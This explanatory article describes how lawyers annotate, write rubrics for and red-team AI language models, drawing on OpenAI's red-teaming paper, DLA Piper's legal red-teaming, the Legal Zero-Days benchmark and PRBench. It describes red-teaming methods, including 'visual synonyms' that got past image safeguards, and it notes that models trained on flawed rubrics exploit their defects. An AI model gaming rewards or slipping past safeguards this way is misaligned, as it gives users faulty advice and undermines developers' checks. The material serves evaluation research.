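# Lawyers as red-teamers and annotators of AI language models

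## What lawyers are asked to judge, and where their judgments enter a model

AI developers hire lawyers to help train and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these lawyers write answers for a model to imitate, or choose the better of two answers it has produced. Others write the criteria for scoring its answers, or do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model produce harmful or faulty output so that the developer can fix the problem. "Lawyers" here includes the licensed attorneys, law graduates and sometimes students whom researchers recruit for studies. Their knowledge also varies by jurisdiction, so someone who qualified in Seoul may know nothing about leases in New York. Developers can instead use crowdworkers, who are paid annotators recruited without regard to professional training.

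The usual argument for paying for annotators with legal training is that lay users cannot reliably judge legal answers. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues point out in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (2025) that a user can check a list of the best restaurants in town against his own experience, but has usually never met his legal problem before and cannot tell whether an answer to it is plausible. His approval is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay participants could tell a model's legal advice from a lawyer's and still favoured the model's, perhaps because it was good or perhaps only because it read well.

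### One question about rent

Suppose a tenant asks a language model whether he may stop paying rent because his landlord won't make repairs, but doesn't say where he lives. In New York, according to an older edition of the New York State Attorney General's *Tenants' Rights Guide*, he may withhold rent, but the landlord may then sue him for non-payment, and he may countersue for breach of the warranty of habitability (the right to a livable home, which the law implies in every residential lease). In England, the housing charity Shelter tells tenants in *Withholding rent for repairs* to keep paying, because a landlord can evict them for arrears even when the boiler is broken. One US statute in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) allows a tenant to respond to a serious enough breach by giving written notice that the lease will end, no sooner than 14 days later, unless the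 landlord fixes the problem.

So the correct reply depends on a fact the tenant left out. The Open University put six questions typical of its law clinic to four chatbots, all now old. The first mistake it listed was about which country's law the answers were based on.

A lawyer can shape this exchange in advance by writing the answer herself. She would ask where the tenant lives, or set out the main possibilities. For New York she would explain that bad conditions can serve as both a defence and a counterclaim in a non-payment case, as the New York State Courts' *Warranty of Habitability* fact sheet does. For England she would add that a tenant can sometimes pay for the repair and deduct the cost from the rent if he follows a set procedure, as Shelter's *Tenant deducts from rent or offsets rent arrears because of disrepair* explains.

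Her answer is then used in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text, in which examples and scores shape how it answers. The developer pairs the question with her text and adjusts the model's internal weights so that each successive word she wrote becomes more probable. The developer hopes the model will then also ask about location when it gets questions she never saw. There is some evidence that small amounts of expert data can have a large effect. Koenecke and colleagues describe an older, smaller model, LEGAL-BERT, that came near human performance at identifying modes of reasoning in US Supreme Court opinions after such training, while GPT-4 and Llama-2 struggled with the instructions that human labellers had used. But that was a labelling task, and open-ended advice may well be harder to teach by example.

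Alternatively, the developer shows the lawyer two answers and asks which is better. One tells the tenant that he must pay; the other tells him that he may withhold rent but should expect a lawsuit. If the tenant lives in New York, she picks the second. This is called preference annotation, and each comparison yields a single choice. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward model as a learned proxy for human preferences. The chatbot then drafts answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the lawyer's choice influences answers that no lawyer reads.

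How well the proxy works for law is uncertain. Huang and colleagues tested models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese-language legal tasks. The best purpose-built reward model picked the verified better answer 78% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.7, a general model prompted to act as judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that a shortage of good legal preference data holds the purpose-built models back, but size seems to explain part of the gap. The two best purpose-built models had about 8 billion parameters, and both beat Qwen3-8B, a general model of that size, which scored 76%.

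A rubric records a lawyer's reasons as a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts such criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. For the tenant, one essential criterion might be that the answer depends on where he lives, and another that the landlord may sue. The legal aid organisation LawNY calls withholding rent "very risky" in *When a Landlord Won't Make Repairs* and recommends making a written request and keeping a copy, which would be a sensible "important" criterion. The pitfall would be any assurance that he cannot lose his home. Rubrics vary in length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a question about the filing form for a contested proxy statement has 2 criteria, and an exercise in weighing objections to an opponent's document requests has 24.

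A model grader (a language model that scores answers in place of a person) can check each criterion and add up the points. The total can serve as a test result or a training reward. *Rubricon* (2026) uses rubrics both ways in medicine. It trained a model on 1,204 health prompts with automatically generated rubrics as the reward, then scored the model on 500 other prompts with expert-written rubrics.

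Mistakes in a rubric matter more once it is used as a reward. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers. In the rent question, an answer that tells an English tenant he is free to stop paying could still get a respectable score if it then gives excellent advice about written notice and keeping copies. Training would then push the model towards more such answers because, as *RubricCraft* (2026) observes, a rubric's defects become the target of the model that trains on it.

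Lawyers can also come in at the last stage, by attacking the finished model. Something close to this happened in public in 2024, when a tenant attorney named Tyrrell asked MyCity, New York City's chatbot for businesses, whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs. His screenshot shows the answer "no", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The reporters entered the same question twice and got two answers that were drastically different from his. One bad transcript is enough to show that a fault can occur, but not to estimate how often it does.

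Nobody had hired Tyrrell, and the chatbot was already in use. A hired red-teamer would give the developer the same sort of material before release: the prompt, the output and an explanation of what is wrong with it. The developer can then have someone write a corrected answer and train on it, keep the prompt as a test for later versions, block the topic, delay the release, or do very little. In this case, the city strengthened its disclaimer, telling visitors not to use the responses as professional advice, but the bot still answered "yes" when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional advice. VICE's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* reports that the bot stayed online until a new mayor closed it in early 2026.

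### Legal risk and legal quality

Asking a lawyer to rate the "legal risk" of an answer is likely to cause problems, because the phrase has at least three meanings and her training helps her differently with each.

An answer may help the user break the law. In tests for The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), the same city chatbot said that landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance. The city bans landlords from rejecting tenants because of the source of their income, and exempts only some small buildings that the owner or the owner's family also occupies. Nothing in the chatbot's answer looks dangerous to a reader who doesn't know the rule, so spotting the problem depends mostly on legal knowledge, which is hardly needed to judge a request for help building a pipe bomb.

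Someone might also be able to sue over the output itself, whatever the user goes on to do. If the tenant names his landlord and the model falsely replies that the man has a conviction for fraud, that could be defamation. If the reply included the landlord's medical history, the problem would be disclosure of personal data. A lawyer knows what a claimant has to prove, and she knows that some of these categories are wider than they sound. Nagl (2026) notes in *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade legal answers, that under EU law an examiner's comments on an exam script count as personal data. But she can't know whether the landlord has a conviction unless someone looks it up.

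Another risk is bad advice that a person relies on. *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026) describes a client who came to a housing clinic with nine legal grounds for her dispute, apparently assembled with AI. Bouzekrai, a law student, found that the issues were real but that some of the advice was incomplete and some was subtly but significantly wrong. Catching such errors is close to lawyers' everyday work. But the size of the risk depends partly on how many people would act on the answer without checking it, and legal training doesn't particularly help in estimating that.

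An answer can carry one of these risks without the others. If an English tenant stops paying rent because a chatbot told him he could, the chatbot has given bad advice, but it has not defamed anyone or helped with a crime. By contrast, instructions for disguising a refusal to rent to a housing voucher holder are harmful because they are accurate. Two competent lawyers could rate either answer differently simply because they have different risks in mind.

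Legal quality is separate from risk, though the two are easily confused. It concerns whether an answer is correct, complete and well argued, and a question often has more than one good answer. Nagl explains that German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, though a weakly argued one may earn fewer points. A polished memo on how to get round the voucher rule is high in both quality and risk, whereas a reply that only tells the tenant to see a lawyer is low in both.

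Lawyers do quite different tasks in published studies, so the results are hard to combine. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven licensed Korean lawyers decided whether an answer covered a given issue and reached the right conclusion. They were not asked to judge its overall quality. The legal experts in *AIReg-Bench* (2025) judged whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. A developer could not learn from either result how reliably lawyers spot an answer that could lead a tenant to lose his home.

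### Measuring agreement

Whatever lawyers judge, a developer needs to know whether another lawyer would have reached the same verdict. Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two lawyers mark the same 100 answers as lawful or unlawful. They agree on 80, and each calls half of the answers unlawful. If they had marked at random at those rates, both would have said "unlawful" on a quarter of the answers and "lawful" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

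If the two lawyers still agree on 80 answers but each flags only 10 as unlawful, with no overlap, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11. The low score seems fair, as they never agreed that an answer was unlawful. This case matters for red-teaming because unlawful answers should be rare in a reasonably good model.

When one verdict is much more common than the other, however, kappa can be low even for raters who agree on nearly everything, so some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In *LP-Eval* (2026), a final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law reached an AC1 of 0.96 on ratings that clustered at the favourable end. The two imaginary lawyers with no overlap would still score about 0.76 on AC1. Comparing studies therefore requires knowing which coefficient each one reports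 and how common the rarer verdict was.

Some studies report agreement only as a percentage. In a double-blind check of 5% of their pairs, Huang and colleagues found 83.9% agreement between human annotators, excluding ties. If each annotator chose the first and second answers about equally often, that would be a kappa of roughly 0.68. The researchers had picked pairs with a clear gap in score, which presumably made agreement easier.

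Some disagreement is systematic. *AIReg-Bench* reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two raters, of 0.651 and attributes much of the disagreement to two annotators who leaned in opposite directions. Without them, the figure would be about 0.79. If a developer hired only one of those two, the labels would be consistent, but the model would pick up that person's leaning.

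Anyone deciding whether to hire lawyers for this work needs to know whether they judge differently from crowdworkers, which failures only they notice, and how much each judgment costs. If a lawyer and a crowdworker agree as often as two lawyers do, paying more for the lawyer gains nothing on that task. Some failures are also far more serious than others. Missing a landlord's refusal to accept a housing voucher matters much more than disagreeing over phrasing. The cost per judgment is important because a chatbot might have to answer many questions about rent alone.

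## How lawyers take part in red-teaming

Tyrrell chose his own question when he tested New York's chatbot. A lawyer hired by a developer usually has less freedom, because the developer decides which version of the model she tests, how she records her findings and often which subjects she covers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI makes those decisions for outside experts. The paper contains little about lawyers in particular, but its steps are easy to apply to the example of the tenant who wants to stop paying rent.

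### How OpenAI runs a campaign

At the start of a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff draft a list of subjects to test, because they have seen the early test results and have expectations about where the new model will be more capable. For each subject, they ideally form a hypothesis about who could harm whom, and how. They then recruit people who can test these hypotheses, and those people may widen the list or make it more specific. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking by the model itself. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, misinformation and bias mattered more.

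Ahmad and colleagues name law and medicine as technical fields in which outsiders bring useful knowledge. For law, they cite *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an academic article by Dahl and colleagues on models that invent law. The article does not describe lawyers working for OpenAI. An appendix to Ahmad and colleagues' paper suggests that testing in law ask what the model can and can't do in legal work, whether it has become over-confident, and whether it makes up more citations. The questions for medicine are almost identical.

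All of these questions concern bad advice that somebody relies on. A lawyer who kept to them would look for false statements about withholding rent but might never ask the model to help a landlord get around the voucher rule, or to write something defamatory about the landlord. The questions are only examples, and Ahmad and colleagues want red-teamers to help shape them, so a good lawyer would presumably add her own.

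OpenAI then has to choose which version of the model to give red-teamers. An early snapshot without safety measures shows what the model can do, in time to influence post-training, but it is harder to use and its faults may be gone before release. A later version with safeguards is closer to what the public will get. Only the released system has all the safeguards in place, including the monitoring that enforces OpenAI's usage rules, but by then the public is already using it.

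For legal questions, it also matters whether the version being tested can search the web. A model answering the rent question from memory might give out-of-date law. With search, it could find the current statute, or it could find Shelter's advice page and apply English rules to a tenant in New York. A lawyer who tested it without search would miss both the improvement and the new mistake.

Testers then receive instructions and an interface. The instructions can cover the model's known strengths and weaknesses, its existing safeguards, and the risks that most concern OpenAI. In exploratory campaigns OpenAI often lets testers try what they like, while in more structured ones it may set the subjects and the imagined attacker beforehand. The ordinary chat product is closest to what a tenant would use. With direct access through the API (the interface that programmers use), a tester can run many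 prompts automatically if she can write code or has help. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms, which can show several answers to one prompt side by side. This comparison would have been useful for testing New York's chatbot, which contradicted itself on withholding rent.

OpenAI asks red-teamers to document their findings, usually in a set format. The record commonly includes the prompt, the output, a category, a risk level, and notes explaining that level. The notes probably matter most for a legal finding. An engineer who reads only "high risk" beside an answer about rent can't tell what to fix. If the lawyer adds that the answer is right only for New York, the engineer can see that the response should have included a question about the user's location.

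After the campaign, OpenAI, not the lawyer, decides whether her finding counts. It checks whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, the company may write one or change how it wants the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. A lawyer could therefore prove that an answer misstates the law, and OpenAI could still treat it as an ordinary error rather than a safety problem.

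OpenAI turns some findings into tests it can rerun on later models. Red-teamers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the red-teamers' prompts. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each request that violated policy.

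This is harder to do in law, because a small change to the prompt can change the right answer. Changing the tenant's location from New York to England, for example, reverses much of the advice, whereas a request for a sexual image is still one however the user words it. Somebody with legal knowledge would have to check the new prompts as well as the original ones.

Ahmad and colleagues admit that this kind of red-teaming is expensive and that its results go out of date as the model changes. They expect people to need more knowledge to judge the risk of an output as models improve, which would favour a housing specialist over a lawyer from another field. They also worry that early access gives red-teamers an unfair advantage in their other work. This could be awkward for lawyers whose clients compete with the developer or are suing it.

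### What OpenAI has disclosed about its lawyers

In 2023, OpenAI invited experts to join a Red Teaming Network, which it could call on at various stages of a model's development. Law was one of 26 fields it listed. Applicants needed demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field but no background in AI, and OpenAI did not ask for a licence to practise law in its announcement. A member recruited for law could therefore be a practising attorney, a law professor or a graduate who had never advised a client.

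OpenAI offered to pay members for their time on projects and said that some might contribute as few as 5 to 10 hours a year. In that time a lawyer could try a fair number of prompts about rent, but could hardly cover the housing law of several countries. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

Members work under non-disclosure agreements, and some of the work may remain confidential indefinitely. OpenAI points out that it has published many red-teaming findings in blog posts and in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The announcement came before the company had chosen any members, so it could not include the number of lawyers who joined. The white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, published a year later, doesn't give a number either. It also attributes no finding to a lawyer and describes no case in which a legal finding changed or delayed a release.

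Ahmad and colleagues give examples of what red-teamers found in other fields, but none from law. Red-teamers of DALL-E found that "visual synonyms" got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. Others found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice. The lack of a legal example is weak evidence that lawyers found nothing, since the paper gives only a handful of examples. A company may also be particularly reluctant to publish a lawyer's opinion that its product broke the law.

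### DLA Piper's method

The law firm DLA Piper has described in more detail what the lawyers do. It sells legal red-teaming to companies and marks its white papers on the subject as attorney advertising, so its description of the procedure is more useful than its claims about how well the procedure works.

*Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim as eliciting responses that could create legal liability or regulatory risk for the company that deploys the model. Harm to the user counts only if somebody could hold the company responsible for it. In a Canadian case the paper cites, Air Canada had to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, even though the chatbot had also linked to the correct policy. But a person can lose money or a home through bad advice and have no claim against whoever supplied the chatbot.

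Attorneys begin by identifying which areas of law apply to the product and sorting the risks into categories. An assistant on a shopping website needs categories for consumer protection and product liability, but usually doesn't need one for insurance regulation. Attorneys also translate vague complaints into legal claims. "Lack of transparency" becomes unfair or deceptive conduct, and "bias" becomes unlawful discrimination. Statutes and court decisions define these claims, so attorneys have something definite to test for. Blair and colleagues accept that a company may also want to avoid toxic output that no law forbids.

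Attorneys who specialise in each area then write the prompts and attack the model, often with data scientists. Some prompts imitate a malicious user. Others imitate an ordinary customer who sets off a bad answer by accident. Blair and colleagues consider such accidents much more likely with chatbots than in cybersecurity. They compare the work to a deposition, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. The attorney asks the same question in different ways and follows up on what the answers reveal. However, many lawyers never take a deposition, and Blair and colleagues offer no evidence that lawyers are better at this kind of questioning than, for example, investigative journalists.

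The attorneys rate the responses to their own attacks, scoring each from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk) and writing down why. Someone who has worked hard to get a bad answer out of a chatbot may be inclined to think it serious, so a second attorney who rated it without knowing how it was obtained would be a useful check. Blair and colleagues describe no such check on the attorneys' scores and give no figure for agreement between attorneys.

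The team then uses the lawyers' scores and explanations to train a model grader, which rates the responses to thousands of machine-written prompts. Lawyers review a sample of these ratings, and the team revises the scoring rubric and prompts if the lawyers' ratings don't match the grader's. The developer receives the responses with the highest legal risk, adds safeguards and can have the lawyers test again.

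### From a housing law to a finding

Blair and colleagues mention New York's chatbot as a public example of the problem, although the firm did not test it for the city. The example shows fairly well how their method would turn a legal duty into a finding.

The duty is the source-of-income rule that the chatbot got wrong. A lawyer would classify it under housing discrimination and record its exemption for some small owner-occupied buildings. She would then need a prompt that an ordinary landlord might type, such as The Markup's question about tenants on rental assistance.

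A lawyer would probably go on to test related cases. She might pose as the owner of a building with forty flats, who can't refuse vouchers, and then as someone who lives in one half of a two-family house, who may be exempt. If the developer fixed the fault crudely, the chatbot might start telling every owner to accept vouchers, and only the second prompt would reveal the new error. She would also repeat each prompt several times, because a chatbot that is wrong once in twenty attempts needs a different remedy from one that is always wrong.

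The chatbot's "no" is hard to score. The answer is clearly wrong, it comes from the city itself, and a landlord who believes it will turn away tenants whom the law protects. These facts support a 4 or a 5. But under the firm's definition, the lawyer should rate the liability of the city, as the deployer. Whether a landlord or a rejected tenant could recover anything from the city is a separate legal question, and a lawyer who thought they couldn't could defend a 2. The instructions therefore need to specify whose risk the scale measures.

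### What the firm reports from its clients

DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes work for Fortune 100 and 500 companies on products that included a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and physicians, and one organisation's internal assistant. By the firm's account, some systems frequently produced potentially unlawful output even when testers did not try to trick them. Clients often ordered the tests just before launch, when problems were expensive to fix. Some clients overcorrected and ended up with chatbots that gave little beyond stock answers.

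DLA Piper found that replacing one component, such as the model that writes summaries, could weaken safeguards that had worked before, even when engineers expected the change to be harmless. If this is common, a months-old legal test is poor evidence about the current product, even if nobody has changed the part the lawyers complained about.

DLA Piper publishes no prompt counts or failure rates, so it is impossible to tell how common this is. "Frequently" could mean one answer in three or one in three hundred. Without those figures, readers also can't judge the firm's statement that red-teaming reduced unwanted output. Client confidentiality explains why the firm names no clients, but it could probably have published pooled rates without identifying anyone.

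DLA Piper also reports that its attorneys found subtle legal risks more effectively than its automated attacks did, but could cover far fewer conversations. The firm has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it was not selling only attorneys' time. It was also developing automated attackers for its attorneys to direct, and had formed an alliance with the AI company Scale AI to offer legal and technical red-teaming together.

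The firm quotes praise from the United Nations' AI for Good platform, a forthcoming Oxford handbook and Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI. The firm chose these quotations, which commend the approach but give no test results. A proper assessment would have lawyers and experienced red-teamers without legal training test the same chatbot, then have other lawyers rate both sets of findings without knowing who produced which.

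Organisations other than law firms also test models against the law. SecurityBrief UK describes LARA, a free tool from the European non-profit foundation Aithos. LARA puts a model in a simulation where it can read emails, use tools or talk to customers, and tests how it acts. Such a simulation could catch faults that question-and-answer tests miss. For example, a model that handles applications for a landlord could skip everyone with a housing voucher without misstating the law.

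### Legal Zero-Days: hiding flaws in statutes

Developers may also want to know whether a model could find dangerous gaps in the law. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) describes a test of this. Volunteer lawyers helped build it by tampering with statutes rather than attacking a model. In cybersecurity, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's developer doesn't know about and so has had no time to fix.

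Sadler and Sherburn set five conditions for a legal zero-day. It must be a new discovery about how one or more laws work and take effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official's decision. It must come from outside the legal system, which rules out disruptive new legislation. It must also cause significant disruption and take weeks or months to fix. Their main example is section 44(i) of the Australian Constitution, which has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017, some members turned out to be dual citizens under other countries' laws. The discovery forced out the Deputy Prime Minister, threatened the government's majority and caused disruption for about 18 months.

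A model that could find such flaws might help someone void an AI safety law or tie up a regulator in an emergency. Sadler and Sherburn think this could make other dangers harder to contain, though they do not claim that it would be catastrophic by itself.

Testing models on real flaws would raise ethical problems, so the lawyers planted artificial ones. Each lawyer took legislation from her own field, looked for a technical clause that much of the rest depended on, and made a small change that seemed to serve a sensible purpose but kept the legislation from performing its core function. Writing one of these puzzles took between 3 and 10 hours, so a member of OpenAI's network who gave only the minimum time could write perhaps one or two a year.

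In one puzzle, slightly altered definitions left a range of harmful conduct outside the prohibition while still matching the plain English meaning of the words. Suppose, for example, that a ban on rejecting voucher holders applies to any "housing provider", and an amendment defines a provider as someone who lets two or more dwellings under one agreement. A landlord who lets forty flats under forty separate leases would escape the ban, even though the amendment looks like tidy drafting.

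Probably only lawyers could write such puzzles. The change has to look unremarkable even to other lawyers who know the statute a little, and its author has to explain exactly how it causes the damage, since that explanation becomes the answer key. The lawyers also cut long statutes down to the sections a model would need. Sadler and Sherburn concede that this may make the puzzles easier than finding a flaw in working legislation.

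Each model received the original law, the altered one, and instructions to act as a reviewer for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel. It had to identify the flaw and explain why it mattered. OpenAI's o3 then graded each response by comparing it with the lawyer's explanation. To check its grading, lawyers scored 25 responses by hand, and o3's scores matched theirs on all 25.

That is encouraging, but even with no errors in a sample of 25, the grader's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. This matters because correct answers were rare. If o3 had wrongly passed one bad answer in twenty, that alone would have produced scores about as high as those of the four weakest models. o3 was also one of the six models under test, so it graded its own answers.

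| Model | Score, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.00% ± 13.50 |
| o3 | 6.67% ± 9.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.19% ± 5.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.33% ± 3.50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.22% ± 3.35 |
| o4-mini | 1.85% ± 2.78 |

*Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adds detail from a later journal version. The nine puzzles came from Australia, the UK, India and Brazil. Four went unsolved by every model, and success rates on the other five ranged from 3% to 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried each puzzle ten times, so its 10% success rate means nine correct answers out of 90.

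Sadler and Sherburn believe that the test can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. They also write that the models did far worse than they would expect of legal experts, but they do not report how lawyers scored on one another's puzzles. Because each puzzle had only one accepted answer, a model that identified a different, genuine flaw would have received no credit.

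The 10% figure is also dated, because all six models are from the first half of 2025 and newer ones may do much better. None of the six could search the web, and Diakopoulos assumes that access to published legal commentary would help a great deal.

More recent evidence comes from Germany, though it isn't a score on the same test. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a team that used language models to look for vulnerabilities in real German law. They report finding a "substantial number" that, as far as they know, nobody had recorded before, and they published only those they thought could not cause serious harm. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of false leads they discarded, so the result can't be compared with a success rate of 10%. The team also accept that courts neutralise most such exploits through interpretation. A German lawyer would have to go through the list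 to establish which exploits, if any, would survive in court.

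## Scoring rubrics written by lawyers

Rubrics written by lawyers let a model grader score thousands of answers, whereas a red-teamer's report describes faults in particular ones. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public set of such rubrics that Scale AI built. The set covers 500 legal tasks, with 9,092 criteria between them, and 600 finance tasks.

### From a client's question to a list of criteria

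Everyone who contributed to the legal tasks holds a JD, the US professional law degree, or a foreign equivalent. They wrote questions in their own fields that they would want answered themselves or that clients had asked them. Just under half of the legal questions take the viewpoint of someone without legal expertise. Scale AI discouraged exam-style problems and encouraged contributors to hint at the jurisdiction, partly because the criteria are less subjective when it is clear which law applies.

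In one sample task, a lawyer's client in New Hampshire used his phone to record a police officer who had searched his house without a warrant. The officer arrested him in his driveway, and he now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The lawyer asks for the best pretrial strategy.

The rubric has more than twenty criteria. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision on recording the police, and 8 for noting that the state's highest court requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping statute. Other criteria reward applying this law to a driveway where anyone might overhear a conversation. Practical advice also earns points, such as 3 for suggesting that the lawyer talk to the prosecutor before filing a motion. Only two criteria deduct points, one for mentioning a case called *State v. Gerring* and the other for mentioning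 defences such as suppression of evidence and the right to a speedy trial.

Weights run from −10 to +10, excluding zero. Rubric writers choose one of six levels of importance and then a number within it. A weight of 8 to 10 is for something the answer fails without, 4 to 7 for something that materially strengthens it, and 1 to 3 for a refinement. The negative levels mirror these, with −8 to −10 for errors that make an answer fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical.

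Each criterion has to test a single point, so that a grader never has to decide what to do with an answer that is half right. It must also contain everything the grader needs. "Cites the leading case" would be a bad criterion, because the grader would have to know which case that is. Criteria in the same rubric should not overlap, though this is evidently hard to avoid. At least three criteria in the New Hampshire rubric give credit for some version of the argument that the officer could not expect privacy in the driveway, so an answer that makes this argument well can earn points for it several times.

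A second expert reviews and edits each task and gives the author feedback. Software also checks the criteria against the drafting rules.

### Calculating the score

PRBench's appendix gives this formula for one answer:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria the answer meets) / (sum of the positive weights)

"Meeting" a negative criterion means committing the fault it describes. A model's overall score is the average across all tasks, or zero if that average is negative.

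Suppose a lawyer writes five criteria for grading replies to the tenant who wants to stop paying rent and doesn't say where he lives. The positive weights add up to 25. The table shows the scores for four possible replies.

| Criterion | Weight | Careful reply | Thorough reply with a false promise | "It depends where you live" | False promise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes clear that the law depends on where he lives | +10 | met | met | met | – |
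| Warns that the landlord may sue for the rent | +8 | met | met | – | – |
| Recommends a written repair request | +5 | met | met | – | – |
| Suggests a source of free legal help | +2 | – | met | – | – |
| Promises that he can't lose his home | −9 | – | met | – | met |
| **Points** | | 23 | 16 | 10 | −9 |
| **Score** | | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.36 |

The careful reply scores highest, as it should. But the thorough reply with a false promise scores higher than the one that only tells him the law varies, even though he could lose his home because of the false promise. The lawyer could fix this by changing the weight to −10 and adding other negative criteria, but she would have to anticipate the problem.

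### Two different kinds of agreement

Akyürek and colleagues had independent experts check whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. The experts approved 93.9% of the criteria. But when two experts applied them to answers, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.589.

Both figures can be true because the experts were answering different questions. For the kappa, they read answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks and decided whether each answer met each criterion. Two housing lawyers could agree that a reply should warn the tenant about a lawsuit but disagree about whether "withholding rent may have legal consequences" is enough of a warning.

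The two figures are also on different scales, since 93.9% is a raw agreement rate and 0.59 is a kappa, which corrects for chance. Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, the leaderboard page for PRBench, reports that the two experts gave the same verdict 79.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.59 with chance agreement of about one half. The fair comparison is therefore between 93.9% and 79.6%. Converting the 93.9% into a kappa would be pointless because a rubric's author has in effect approved every criterion in it, and kappa is zero when one rater always gives the same verdict, however often the other agrees.

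At 79.6% agreement, two experts would differ on three or four of the 17 criteria in a typical legal rubric. Over hundreds of tasks, random differences mostly average out. They matter more in training, where the score of a single answer affects what the model learns. The 93.9% figure is also limited, since approving each item on a list doesn't show that the list is complete.

The best model grader, GPT-4.1, had an average kappa of 0.605 with the two experts. This is slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 grades better than a lawyer. The difference is tiny, and the experts scored slightly higher on macro F1, another measure of agreement (0.813 against 0.802). These figures also combine law and finance. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the grader because it cost less and scored almost the same, at 0.603. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower,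 at 0.535.

### Scores at release and since

When PRBench came out in November 2025, GPT-5 Pro had the top legal score, 0.50. It also led on the hard subset, the 250 legal tasks on which the tested models did worst, with 0.37. That score doesn't mean that 37% of its answers were right. Akyürek and colleagues report no score for a human lawyer, so it is unclear how far these results fall short of a competent lawyer's work.

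By October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led the full legal set with 61.6 out of 100, according to Scale Labs, and Claude Fable 5 had 52.6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4, below the older GPT-5 Pro's 49.9 and about the same as o3, a model from 2025. It would be odd if OpenAI's models had not improved at legal work in that time. Perhaps much of each rubric reflects what its author chose to mention, and more capable models are no better at guessing those choices. The tasks and rubrics are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training. Scale AI kept some tasks private to check for this.

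*Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) reports recent scores on the hard subset of 0.352 for the company's Thomson-1-Large, 0.333 for GPT-5.5 and 0.315 for Claude Opus 4.8. The company has a commercial interest in the results, and the comparison is uneven because it ran GPT-5.5 without its reasoning mode and gave its own model extra computation when answering. Still, none of these scores exceeds the 0.37 from 2025.

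Small criteria let researchers see where a model loses points. On a cluster of criteria about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. A developer could act on a result like this more easily than on an overall score.

### Shared standards in LexRubric

The drafting rules for PRBench mostly concern the form of a criterion, so two lawyers could follow them all and still disagree about whether a chatbot should ask a tenant where he lives before advising him. In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to settle such disagreements in advance for Chinese law. Their benchmark has 649 questions and 12,337 criteria. Most of the questions come from real requests for legal advice, and the rest are in the style of the judicial examination.

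Legal experts agreed on eight standards for recurring situations before anyone wrote a rubric. The standards cover legal emergencies, missing information, differences between jurisdictions, legal documents, the user's level of expertise, uncertainty, depth of reasoning, and ethics and safety. Each standard distinguishes several cases and describes a good response to each. The standard on jurisdiction would apply to the tenant because his location matters and he has not given it, so an answer should not simply assume one. A lawyer writing a rubric about a dismissed employee would follow the same standard.

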